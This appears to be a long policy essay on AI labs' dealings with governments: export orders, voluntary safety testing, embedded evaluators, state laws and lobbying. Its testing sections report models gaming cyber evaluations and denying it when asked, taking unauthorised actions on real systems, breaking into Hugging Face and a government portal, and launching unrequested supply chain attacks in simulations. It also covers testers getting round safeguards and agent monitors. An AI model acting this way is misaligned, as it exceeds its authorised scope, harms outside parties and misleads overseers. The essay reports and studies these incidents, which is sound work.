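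OpenAI could in principle refuse the request, but it had also just seen the Commerce Department shut down Anthropic's best product. That gave it a strong reason to comply, and its cooperation may owe as much to Anthropic's experience as to its own friendships in Washington.

There are only two cases, and the government has made only some of its reasons public, so nobody can tell which of these explanations is right or show that Anthropic suffered for its quarrel with the Pentagon. The cases do show that cooperation and good relations don't guarantee a lab control over its releases. Anthropic received a sudden order despite regular contact with the government and testing before launch, and OpenAI still had a restricted launch despite being on good terms with the government. The government's response to a similar flaw found in an OpenAI model after release would be a better test of the explanations.

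### Who should choose the customers

Altman wrote on X that extensive safety tests were "not a bad idea", but added, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers", CNA reported. OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that this kind of access process shouldn't become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including those who defend computer systems.

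Suppose two security firms compete for the same hospital contracts and only one is among the 20 partners. For two weeks, that firm can search its clients' systems with a better model than its rival has. The rival can't find out why officials left it off the list or appeal the decision. This could happen without any corruption, but an official who wanted to reward a friend could do so with little risk of being caught. When Trump signed the June order, Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute warned that government involvement in choosing partners could become a weapon against companies in conflict with the administration.

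Supporters of vetting also have a good case. Withdrawing a model doesn't undo an attack already carried out with it. If defenders get the model first, they can repair weaknesses before criminals find them. Victoria Espinel, head of the industry group Business Software Alliance, praised the executive order for this phased approach in TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review*. Officials may also know of threats that they can't share with a lab. And a lab that wants to make money from a new model isn't the best judge of whether that model is safe to sell.

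Someone has to choose the customers in any limited release. Anthropic chose them for Glasswing, and a company has its own reasons to favour some customers over others, so handing the choice back to the labs would not make it fair. Published criteria and a right of appeal would do more for fairness, whether the government or a lab chooses.

Even as it shut its models down, Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. It argued that if officials applied the same standard to every lab, new releases would essentially stop, since no lab can make a model's safeguards perfect. That is probably exaggerated, but officials have never said how serious a flaw must be before they act.

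Dean Ball, the former Trump adviser who has criticised the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, calls the result an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules. Members of both parties raised similar concerns at Kessler's hearing. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the administration increasingly makes policy through private letters to individual companies. Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before paying for more enforcement. Kessler replied that he didn't think more regulation "equates to more national security".

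### The unpublished review framework

In early August, the administration finished the framework that the June order called for. Companies that attended a White House meeting agreed to it, but officials decided not to publish it, according to Fortune (2026). Most of the industry therefore doesn't know which models it covers or who the "trusted partners" are.

Under the June order, a lab may ask whether a model it is developing counts as a "covered frontier model", and the director of the NSA decides, using tests that may be classified. If it does, the lab can give the government access for up to 30 days before other partners get the model. The order also requires protections for the lab's intellectual property and against insider leaks, as Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains. Thirty days is longer than either delay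 in June, though a lab could use the time for its own final tests.

The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026) reports, citing anonymous sources who spoke to Axios, that the framework covers closed models and exempts open ones. If so, officials have left out the models that nobody can recall after release. They may have thought it impractical to review open models, particularly since many of the best come from China, but releasing a dangerous model openly does not make it safer.

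Officials have good reason to keep the tests secret, since labs could train models to pass published tests and attackers might learn what the government fears most. But this doesn't justify hiding the deadlines or the process for challenging a decision. In September a coalition of groups from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. CBS News reported that month, in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, that it was still not public. Stan (2026) noted in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview.

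The large labs at the meeting know the rules for releasing a model, but a lab that keeps its distance may have to guess them. The framework is voluntary, so a lab can still decline the review. But when Representative Ami Bera asked Kessler whether the government could compel the next lab to come forward, Kessler answered that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they don't come forward.

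## What joint testing has done for safety practice

Kessler's bureau can restrict a model by order, but most government testing depends on a lab's consent. CAISI, which is in the same department, and UK AISI both test models under voluntary agreements. When they find a problem, the lab decides what to do about it, so the best measure of their work is what labs have changed as a result.

### What testers can see and do

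The agreements that Anthropic and OpenAI signed with the American institute in August 2024 are not legally binding, as Jackson (2024) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*. In May 2026 CAISI also signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. In 2024 the institute promised to give the labs feedback on safety in close collaboration with its British counterpart. NIST's 2026 announcement doesn't mention Britain, but it describes a taskforce of national security specialists from across the American government who comment on the tests and may take part in them.

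The labs have been more specific about what testers receive. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the company gave UK AISI unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, models with some guardrails removed, its internal policy on biological misuse, and the written reasoning of the programs that monitor users. OpenAI also switched off the system that would normally have banned the testers' accounts. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the company gave both institutes versions of its models ranging from completely unprotected to fully protected, along with live scores from its filters.

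Testers need access to the model with its filter off because they can't tell why an attack on the public version failed. If someone asks a model for help with a dangerous task 100 times and gets nothing useful, either the model lacks the knowledge or a filter is blocking it. With the filter off, a tester can find out which and then measure how much protection the filter adds.

The rules on publication are less clear. UK AISI publishes some results itself, but NIST did not explain in either of its announcements who decides what the public may read about an American test. Private testers have had less freedom. The contract excerpts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) required outside assessors to get the company's written approval before publishing. OpenAI said it reviewed their work for confidentiality and factual accuracy.

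Neither announcement gives the testers power to delay a release. The testers can warn the lab and other officials, and those officials may then use a compulsory power, as the Commerce Department did with its export order in June.

### What the labs repaired in 2025

CAISI found two previously unknown weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI had early access to learn how the product worked, and it later attacked the version that OpenAI released in July 2025. In some circumstances, the weaknesses would have let a skilled attacker take over the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. The complete attack worked about half the time. OpenAI says it fixed the weaknesses within one business day of hearing about them.

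The product was already on sale by then, so the finding led to a better safeguard but didn't affect the launch. Early access had helped CAISI understand the system, but it didn't protect the first customers.

UK AISI's work on biological misuse lasted longer. From May 2025 until OpenAI released GPT-5 in August, the two teams met about once a week. UK AISI would find a way around the safeguards, OpenAI would strengthen them, and UK AISI would try again. This produced more than a dozen detailed reports, which led to changes in the product, better enforcement of the rules, and further training of the filters. OpenAI says that by the end, anyone trying to get around the whole system would have needed sophisticated techniques and would have set off many warnings while developing them.

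Anthropic had both institutes test its "constitutional classifiers", the filters it uses to stop people from getting around Claude's safeguards. The testers found several weaknesses, some before release and some after. Anthropic patched most of these individually, but it redesigned the system to fix one because a patch would have left similar weaknesses open. The redesign is the most substantial change that either company reports.

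Both accounts appeared on 12 September 2025, and both companies benefit from looking safe. Neither account includes a before-and-after figure, such as the share of attacks that the filters stopped. But the repairs they describe are specific, and the institutes could have contradicted an invented one, so the accounts are reasonably good evidence that joint testing improved safeguards. Neither company says it postponed a launch because of a finding, and OpenAI deliberately kept the British work separate from individual launches.

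### Similar results and different releases

In April 2026, UK AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic had just withheld from the public, on a simulated company network. Taking over the network required 32 steps, which UK AISI estimated would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

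In UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the test network had no human defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. Mythos could probably attack a small, badly protected company once it had access to the network, but UK AISI couldn't say whether it would succeed against a well-defended one.

In May the institute tested a newer version of Mythos, which finished the same network in six of ten attempts. With so few attempts, that improvement could be luck, but the new version also completed a second network in three of ten attempts, which the earlier one had never done. As UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* points out, a test result can go out of date while the model's name stays the same. If a lab keeps training a model after the government has tested it, customers may receive a more capable version than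 the one officials tested.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the first network in three of ten attempts, the same as the original Mythos. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) cites sceptics who point out that the two models performed about equally on a range of cyber tests. The labs had similar test results, but each made its own decision about release. Anthropic gave Mythos only to selected organisations, while OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public with filters and kept the most sensitive uses for vetted customers. Anthropic may have drawn on the British results when it restricted access to Mythos, but it announced this before UK AISI published them.

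OpenAI's approach depended on GPT-5.5's safeguards. UK AISI also tested these, and its experts found a general way around them in six hours. OpenAI says it fixed the problem and that its own outside testers confirmed the final version blocked every serious attack they had verified. But UK AISI couldn't properly test the final version before release, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026).

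The finding led OpenAI to change a safeguard, but the public had to take the company's word that the change worked. A lab could avoid this by promising not to release a model until the government has tested the final safeguards. If it takes six hours to break the first version, testing the revised version needn't delay a launch by more than a few days, though a safeguard that kept failing would take longer.

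### When a test reached the real internet

On 25 July 2026 UK AISI began another set of cyber tests, in which models had to break into three connected simulated networks and retrieve a hidden item. In 10 of the 122 runs, the models took unauthorised actions, 19 in total. Some of these actions involved real accounts and services outside the simulation.

OpenAI (2026) published an account on 4 August, the day after UK AISI told it what had happened. GPT-5.6 Sol took two of the 19 actions, and another lab's models took the rest. UK AISI had given the models internet access so that conditions would be closer to a real attacker's, and it had switched off the filters on OpenAI's model. It had told the models which networks to attack but not how they could use the internet, and it considers this omission a possible cause of the actions.

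UK AISI detected unusual data transfers through its monitoring on 28 July, three days after the tests began, and contained the activity within about an hour. A commentator quoted by SecurityBrief UK was worried that one attack had failed only because a person caught the bad code and rejected it.

UK AISI had warned that same month that every model it tested had tried to cheat on its cyber evaluations at least some of the time, by doing something prohibited or outside the task (Axios, *AI's alarming new skill*, 2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. When questioned afterwards, the models often did not admit it.

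The July incident mostly exposed problems with how people test models. OpenAI promised to review how it agrees the scope of outside tests, when it allows internet access or weaker safeguards, and when a tester must stop. It didn't announce a change to GPT-5.6 Sol, which had been on sale for more than two weeks. The review will make testing safer if it leads to better monitoring, but it could also make labs slower to hand over models without their safeguards.

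### UK AISI's result on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI began releasing its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September. In the model's documentation, OpenAI claims that Astra respects security boundaries better than GPT-5.6 Sol and stays within its authorised scope more reliably. In the company's own simulation of 54,218 programming tasks, Astra triggered 34 serious warnings and Sol triggered 73, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*.

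UK AISI's test gave the opposite ranking. The institute ran a pre-release version of Astra in a simulation, with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off, to see whether the model would carry out a supply chain attack, which reaches victims through software they rely on. Nobody had asked for such an attack, and the targets were outside the task. Astra completed one in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol, as The Next Web reported when UK AISI published the result on 28 September.

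Both results can be true, because OpenAI measured how often problems arose in ordinary programming work, where most tasks give a model little reason to break the rules, while UK AISI created a situation in which breaking them would help. Astra might behave better than Sol in ordinary work and still be more inclined, or just more able, to launch an attack when one is useful. Even OpenAI's simulation gave slight evidence of this, since Astra searched for passwords and other credentials more often than Sol did.

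This is a good argument for outside testing, because a customer who had read only OpenAI's comparison would have thought Astra the safer model in every respect. But UK AISI's result appeared more than three weeks after the release began. OpenAI may have known of it earlier, since UK AISI had tested a pre-release version. OpenAI's filters might also stop many such attacks in practice. Even so, the release went ahead, and OpenAI hasn't publicly attributed any change in the model to this finding.

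### Objections to voluntary testing

Transformer's main complaint is that a lab has no obligation to listen. On this view, the GPT-5.5 episode left a private company to judge its own work when national security was at stake. The best reply is that voluntary testing has produced unusually deep access. A law might require a lab to submit its model, but legislators would struggle to specify weekly meetings or a custom version of the product to suit the tester's latest idea. That reply is strong when the aim is to improve safeguards, but weak when the tester thinks the model shouldn't be released at all, because cooperating would then go against the lab's commercial interest.

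Testers may also avoid upsetting labs that could cut off their access. UK AISI's record is somewhat reassuring. It has reported getting around GPT-5.5's safeguards, how often both labs' models cheated, and the result on Astra, and the labs have kept working with it. But outsiders can't tell what it chose not to publish. Government testers may also face pressure from their own governments. In April, the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to run CAISI, then changed its mind as he was starting the job, according to a report that Transformer cites.

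Government testing may also reassure people more than it should. OpenAI argues that outside analysis builds "accountability and trust in our systems", and many customers will take "the government tested this" to mean "the government approved this". But officials helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, and the Commerce Department still restricted it three days later.

UK AISI states the limits of its tests. Labs that mention those tests could likewise say which version the government examined, whether it retested the safeguards after repairs, and what it didn't examine. A hospital or bank would learn more from a short notice with those three facts than from the name of an official institute.

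Finally, tests before release can miss what a model does over weeks of real use. In July, OpenAI suspended internal access to a model built for long tasks after watching its own staff use it and seeing failures that its pre-release tests had missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that the company then used those failures to design new tests.

### Evaluators inside the labs

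If tests of a finished model miss too much, outsiders can instead watch the lab at work. The idea gained support after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate, two of them from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. They first had two days on site and eventually got six. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered much worse than a human researcher's.

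On 12 September, Amodei promised to embed outside evaluators at Anthropic with access comparable to an employee's. Altman quickly promised the same at OpenAI. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that both companies then negotiated for considerable control over what the evaluators could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets.

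Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR employees were working inside the company. OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo's agreement is the easiest to compare with METR's work at Anthropic because it also involves six people.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access to systems | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams have, except customer data, privileged legal material and model architecture | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records, with exceptions for security, technical and intellectual property reasons |
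| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages employees to share information | Only staff OpenAI has approved, unless OpenAI is involved first |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions, which METR may challenge in public | Two reports, in which OpenAI can request redactions but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Progress | Team in place by mid-October | Four-month project with no start date announced in mid-November |

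Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports some of Anthropic's terms. Apollo's start date was still unknown, according to *OpenAI допустит независимых аудиторов к своим ИИ-моделям для проверки на саботаж* on the Russian technology site The Geek.

Anthropic has come much closer to keeping its promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Employees' conversations often reveal problems that nobody has written up formally. If an OpenAI engineer told Apollo over lunch that her team had ignored a warning, Apollo couldn't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo could prove it independently. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could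 still report that the company had declined.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi welcomes OpenAI's four embedded evaluation projects but points out that none checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. METR's first project covers one large training run, which OpenAI acknowledges is narrower than METR had proposed. OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators. Assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list.

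Staff may be reluctant to speak anyway. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. Two of them believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes that. One of the two said former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outsiders, and an approved list of contacts is unlikely to reassure them.

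Anthropic's programme has its own conflicts of interest. The first evaluator it named was the consulting firm Accenture, which already had a joint business group with Anthropic. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, a group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the lab. In October, Accenture and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, were at an early stage of their work and had less access than METR. SecureBio still needed Anthropic's approval to publish.

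METR is more financially independent. It doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, though labs have given it access and let it use their models for free. In August it reported about $71 million in new funding commitments. But a lab that dislikes METR's conclusions can decline to invite it back. An embedded evaluator also learns more than a government tester but can't stop a release, so its main sanction is publicity.

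### Whether distance makes a lab stricter

Anthropic loosened one of its most important safety promises in the same week that it stood up to the Pentagon, so resisting a government doesn't necessarily go with strictness about safety. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company handles increasingly dangerous models, had committed it to pause development if its safeguards weren't adequate. Semafor reported that under a new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. That version took effect on 24 February 2026, the day Amodei met Hegseth and two days before he refused the Pentagon's terms.

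Anthropic held firm on what a powerful customer may do with Claude, but gave way to competition on when it should stop building a better Claude. That makes sense commercially, because losing the Pentagon contract would cost Anthropic a small part of its revenue, whereas if it paused, it could lose its place among the leading labs.

The new policy was stricter on Anthropic in another respect, since it relies on published reports on its models' risks, which outsiders can review. For the first of these reports, METR saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version and got answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. This scrutiny is useful, but a critical review can't replace a promise to stop. By October, METR was reviewing a later report while some of its staff worked inside Anthropic.

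OpenAI, which was on better terms with the Pentagon, wasn't consistently stricter or more open. It learned in August that one of its agents had got into an Australian government portal, an incident that ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes as hacking. It told the Australian government on 10 September, at least ten days and perhaps nearly six weeks later. Some delay may have been reasonable while OpenAI worked out what had happened, but a government whose system has been breached needs an early warning so it can check for damage, even if the details turn out to be wrong.

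After the British incident in July, OpenAI published its account within a day of hearing about it from UK AISI, which already had the facts and was publishing its own report. A lab may disclose faster when a government tester could disclose first, which is a practical argument for joint testing. Two incidents are too few to establish this, and the Australian one may have taken longer to investigate.

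Anthropic's record on incidents doesn't clearly favour keeping a distance from governments either. On 30 July it reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents. Anadolu Agency reported that these dated back to April. Anthropic and OpenAI have also undergone some of the same checks. METR staff spent three weeks in March attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its own agents, and one employee each from METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, did the same at OpenAI in the autumn. Both teams found new weaknesses.

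The labs' relations with the Pentagon therefore predict little about their safety practice, and their relations with testers seem to matter more. The clearest repairs followed months of contact with testers who had deep access and weren't buying the labs' products. A lab can have that contact without selling to the military. xAI worked with the military first, winning a Pentagon contract in July 2025 and accepting "all lawful use" by February 2026. CAISI didn't announce a testing agreement with it until May 2026.

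## What each approach has achieved in law and policy

A tester can persuade one lab to repair a safeguard, but only a government can require every lab to have one. Those who want labs to work closely with governments and those who want labs to keep their distance both expect their approach to produce better rules.

### How to tell whether a lab had influence

The best first step is to compare what the lab asked for, preferably in writing, with what officials enacted. The dates matter too, because a lab can't have caused a decision that officials made before the lab asked. It also helps to know who else wanted the same thing, since a lab's support may have changed nothing if the governor, the unions and several campaign groups were already asking for the rule.

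Labs often back measures that are already likely to pass. Suppose one chamber has approved a bill unanimously and a lab endorses it a week before the final vote. The lab can truthfully say it supported the law, and the bill's sponsor will be grateful, but the bill would probably have passed anyway.

A lab's public statements may also differ from the lobbying it funds. A trade association can oppose a bill while its members stay polite about it in public. Lobbying disclosures show which bills a company lobbied on, but not whether it supported or opposed them, as Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) points out.

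### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 is a good test because several of the requests are public. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill by State Senator Scott Wiener after a backlash from technology companies. Newsom then asked a group of experts for a report, and Wiener wrote a narrower bill based on it. This time Wiener approached the major labs directly, according to *Gavin Newsom signs first-in-nation AI safety law* (2025).

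The law makes the largest developers publish how they manage catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. They must also publish a report with each new model and tell the state about serious incidents, usually within 15 days.

Legislators cut the bill considerably before it passed. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists the changes legislators made to meet opponents' concerns. They dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and reduced the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. They also removed whistleblower protection for contractors, who can include outside testers.

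| Who asked | Request | The bill as amended in September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Treat a lab as compliant if it signs the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency | The state may accept federal laws, regulations or guidance that are at least as strict |
| OpenAI | Spare smaller developers | The main duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue, up from $100 million |
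| Anthropic | Require more detail about tests and safeguards | Simpler disclosure than in earlier drafts |
| Anthropic | Let regulators update the rules | The attorney general lost the power to adjust who is covered, and a state department makes recommendations instead |
| Three trade groups | Cover models by risk, not by the size of the developer | The revenue threshold stayed |

Anthropic was the only frontier lab among the supporters the committee named, but there is little sign that it shaped the bill's text. The state senate had already passed the bill 37–0 when Anthropic (2025) endorsed it on 8 September, three days after the last major amendments. Its two requests in the table were for later improvements, and those amendments had just moved the bill in the opposite direction. Anthropic also acknowledged that the law would "formalize practices" that it and other labs already followed.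 Its endorsement may have reassured Newsom, who had vetoed the previous bill, but nobody can show that he would have refused to sign without it.

OpenAI did slightly better by asking for less regulation. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), OpenAI's head of global affairs asked Newsom to accept other governments' frameworks in place of California's. A clause in the bill only partly allowed this, since neither the EU code nor an individual testing agreement would be enough by itself. After Newsom signed the bill, OpenAI praised its "critical path toward harmonization with the federal government" (Fortune, 2025). Other companies also wanted one national standard, so OpenAI can't take sole credit for the clause.

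OpenAI's letter shows what a lab might hope to gain from working closely with government. Under its proposal, a lab could have satisfied a compulsory state law by signing a voluntary testing agreement with CAISI. OpenAI argued that testing by a well-equipped federal body would be more useful than a report to California. That may be right, but a lab can leave a voluntary agreement when it becomes inconvenient.

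Meta called the law "a positive step" after Newsom signed it. The committee did not name Google among the supporters. Tech Policy Press reported that industry groups that include some of the labs had urged Newsom to veto the bill, so a lab's mild public comments don't reliably show which side its membership fees supported.

Less than a year later, one of the cuts looked like a mistake. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and California's disclosure rules didn't cover the incident, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The September amendments had limited several kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm, and a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. OpenAI disclosed the attack anyway, then asked California to strengthen the law, including its cybersecurity rules for models still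 in development.

### New York, Washington and Brussels

Other disputes had different winners, and it is often harder to tell what decided them.

| Measure | What the companies wanted | Result | What probably mattered most |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Anthropic endorsed it, OpenAI wanted other frameworks to count, and Meta welcomed the final law | Signed in September 2025 after large cuts | Private talks over the terms, following a public fight in 2024 |
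| RAISE Act, New York | OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the final version and called for a federal law | Signed in December 2025 with much smaller fines | Talks between the governor and legislators, under industry pressure |
| Ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws | Anthropic opposed it, while OpenAI, Google and Meta favoured federal rules that would override the states | The US Senate removed it 99–1 in July 2025 | Public opposition from both parties |
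| AI chip sales to China | Anthropic wanted tighter limits, and Nvidia wanted looser ones | President Trump allowed more sales in December 2025, and Congress was still arguing a year later | Private access to the president |
| EU code of practice | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta refused | Published in July 2025 as a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act | A long drafting process with about a thousand participants |

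The RAISE Act, sponsored by Assembly member Alex Bores, followed much the same course as SB 53. The legislature passed it with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated changes that brought it closer to California's law and cut the fines to $1 million and $3 million. Labs must still report serious incidents within 72 hours, much sooner than California requires.

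In both states, opponents failed to stop the law but got much weaker terms. Public concern probably kept the bills alive, while the details depended on negotiations that outsiders couldn't follow. A lab with good access may therefore have its greatest effect on thresholds, fines and definitions, which few voters hear about.

The proposed federal ban on enforcing state AI laws was different because the fight over it was mostly public. Amodei argued against it in a newspaper article in June 2025. But 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors also objected, so Anthropic can claim only a small part of the credit for the 99–1 Senate vote against it.

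OpenAI had tried a more direct route in March 2025, when it proposed regulatory relief in return for cooperation with the federal government, according to Exame. In December Trump signed an order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. This gave companies that wanted state laws overridden part of what the Senate had refused them. But an order can't repeal a state law, and political groups were still fighting over the issue in the November 2026 elections.

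The chip dispute is the clearest success for private access, though it benefited Nvidia, a supplier to the labs, rather than a lab itself. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump at the White House days before the president agreed to let the company sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. Nvidia had also raised its federal lobbying spending from $640,000 in 2024 to $6 million in 2025, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026).

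Trump had his own reasons, including a 25% share of the revenue for the government. Some of his advisers also believed that China should depend on American chips. Anthropic had argued publicly for years that such sales were dangerous, but its arguments had no visible effect on this decision.

Meta kept the greatest distance in Europe. It refused to sign the code because it thought the text created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. It must still obey the Act, so its refusal changed only how it shows compliance. OpenAI promised to sign and used that promise to seek lighter treatment in California, where it presented the code as a substitute for state rules.

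### What the labs spend on lobbying

Anthropic, which quarreled publicly with the Pentagon, now spends more on federal lobbying than OpenAI. Anthropic reported $3.53 million for the first half of 2026 and OpenAI $2.22 million, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of a Financial Times report. In the third quarter, Anthropic reported another $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, the highest quarterly figure so far for each. Their nine-month totals were about $5.6 million for Anthropic and $3.8 million for OpenAI.

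The older technology companies spend more on lobbying. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026), published by Semafor, reports that Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter alone. That is slightly more than Anthropic spent in nine months. Google regularly spends over $3 million a quarter, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026). Meta and Google also lobby on many subjects besides AI, so not all of that money went toward influencing AI rules.

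Some published totals for lobbying spending are inconsistent. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter, but the figures in the companies' filings add up to $5.79 million. Infobae attributes the gap to different accounting methods. Either way, spending has risen quickly. According to POGO, roughly half of what the three companies have spent on lobbying since the start of 2024 was spent in 2026.

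The filings give some indication of each company's priorities. Anthropic listed export controls and children's online safety, among other subjects. OpenAI listed copyright, security tests of advanced models, and antitrust protection for companies that share information. Neither list shows what the company told officials or whether anyone changed their mind.

### The money in the 2026 elections

Two networks of political committees spent far more than the labs' lobbyists. Leading the Future wants light federal rules, and its backers include OpenAI president Greg Brockman and venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Public First wants stricter rules, and its donors include Amodei. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, a syndicated Bloomberg report, puts Public First's spending on the elections at over $63 million and Leading the Future's at $54 million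 or more, based on the groups' own or reported figures.

The labs did not give these sums directly. Brockman gave $25 million of his own money to Leading the Future, then backed out of giving another $25 million. Amodei gave $1 million to Public First. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), published in The Intercept, reports that Anthropic gave millions more to a non-profit linked to the network, on condition that it not spend the money on elections. Even with that condition, the gift could increase campaign spending, because the group can use it to pay for policy work and spend more of its other donors' money on campaigns.

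Outsiders can't always trace the money. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which relays more of The Intercept's analysis, says Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies. A watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

The most expensive fight was over Bores, who wrote New York's law and ran for Congress in 2026. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him. He lost the Democratic primary in June, although a candidate can lose for many reasons that have nothing to do with AI.

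Both networks pulled back after that. Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general-election races, and campaign observers told him the groups had realised how unpopular AI had become.

The networks' success rates are a poor measure of whether their money affected the results. Leading the Future backed 48 candidates for Congress, of whom at least 41 won, while Public First backed 17, of whom 10 won. But many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats and were likely to win anyway.

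Politicians may also disagree with their donors. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida and supported state AI rules that the group's funders opposed. Public First has more promising allies, including Wiener, who will enter the House in January. It gave $3 million to a committee supporting him, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*. But Wiener wrote SB 53 before that donation, so the money may have helped an ally win office without changing his views.

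Not all of the money from the two main AI networks goes toward opposing regulation, as Public First's spending shows. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", which is closer to the truth if personal donations are included. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave a total of $116 million, mainly to Republicans, and that Brockman and his wife gave $50 million, mostly to Republican campaigns. Those donors may have had reasons to give other than opposing AI regulation.

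Opponents of regulation also get more for their money, because a bill must pass both chambers and usually needs the president's signature, and they only have to block it at one of those steps. Public opinion may now offset some of that advantage. Two-thirds of voters in NBC's exit poll thought AI would do society more harm than good, and dozens of Democrats won after campaigning against the technology industry. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, expects members of Congress to fear those voters more than the industry's money.

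### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement with Trump. ("Super intelligence" is the term he ordered federal agencies to use for AI.) Amodei signed for Anthropic, Brockman for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI and Huang for Nvidia.

The companies agreed to four layers of checks:

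- controls that watch for dangerous abilities and stop models from getting into systems they shouldn't;
- an internal team to make sure the controls work;
- an outside auditor;
- a review by a committee of the board.

Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes the arrangement as voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*.

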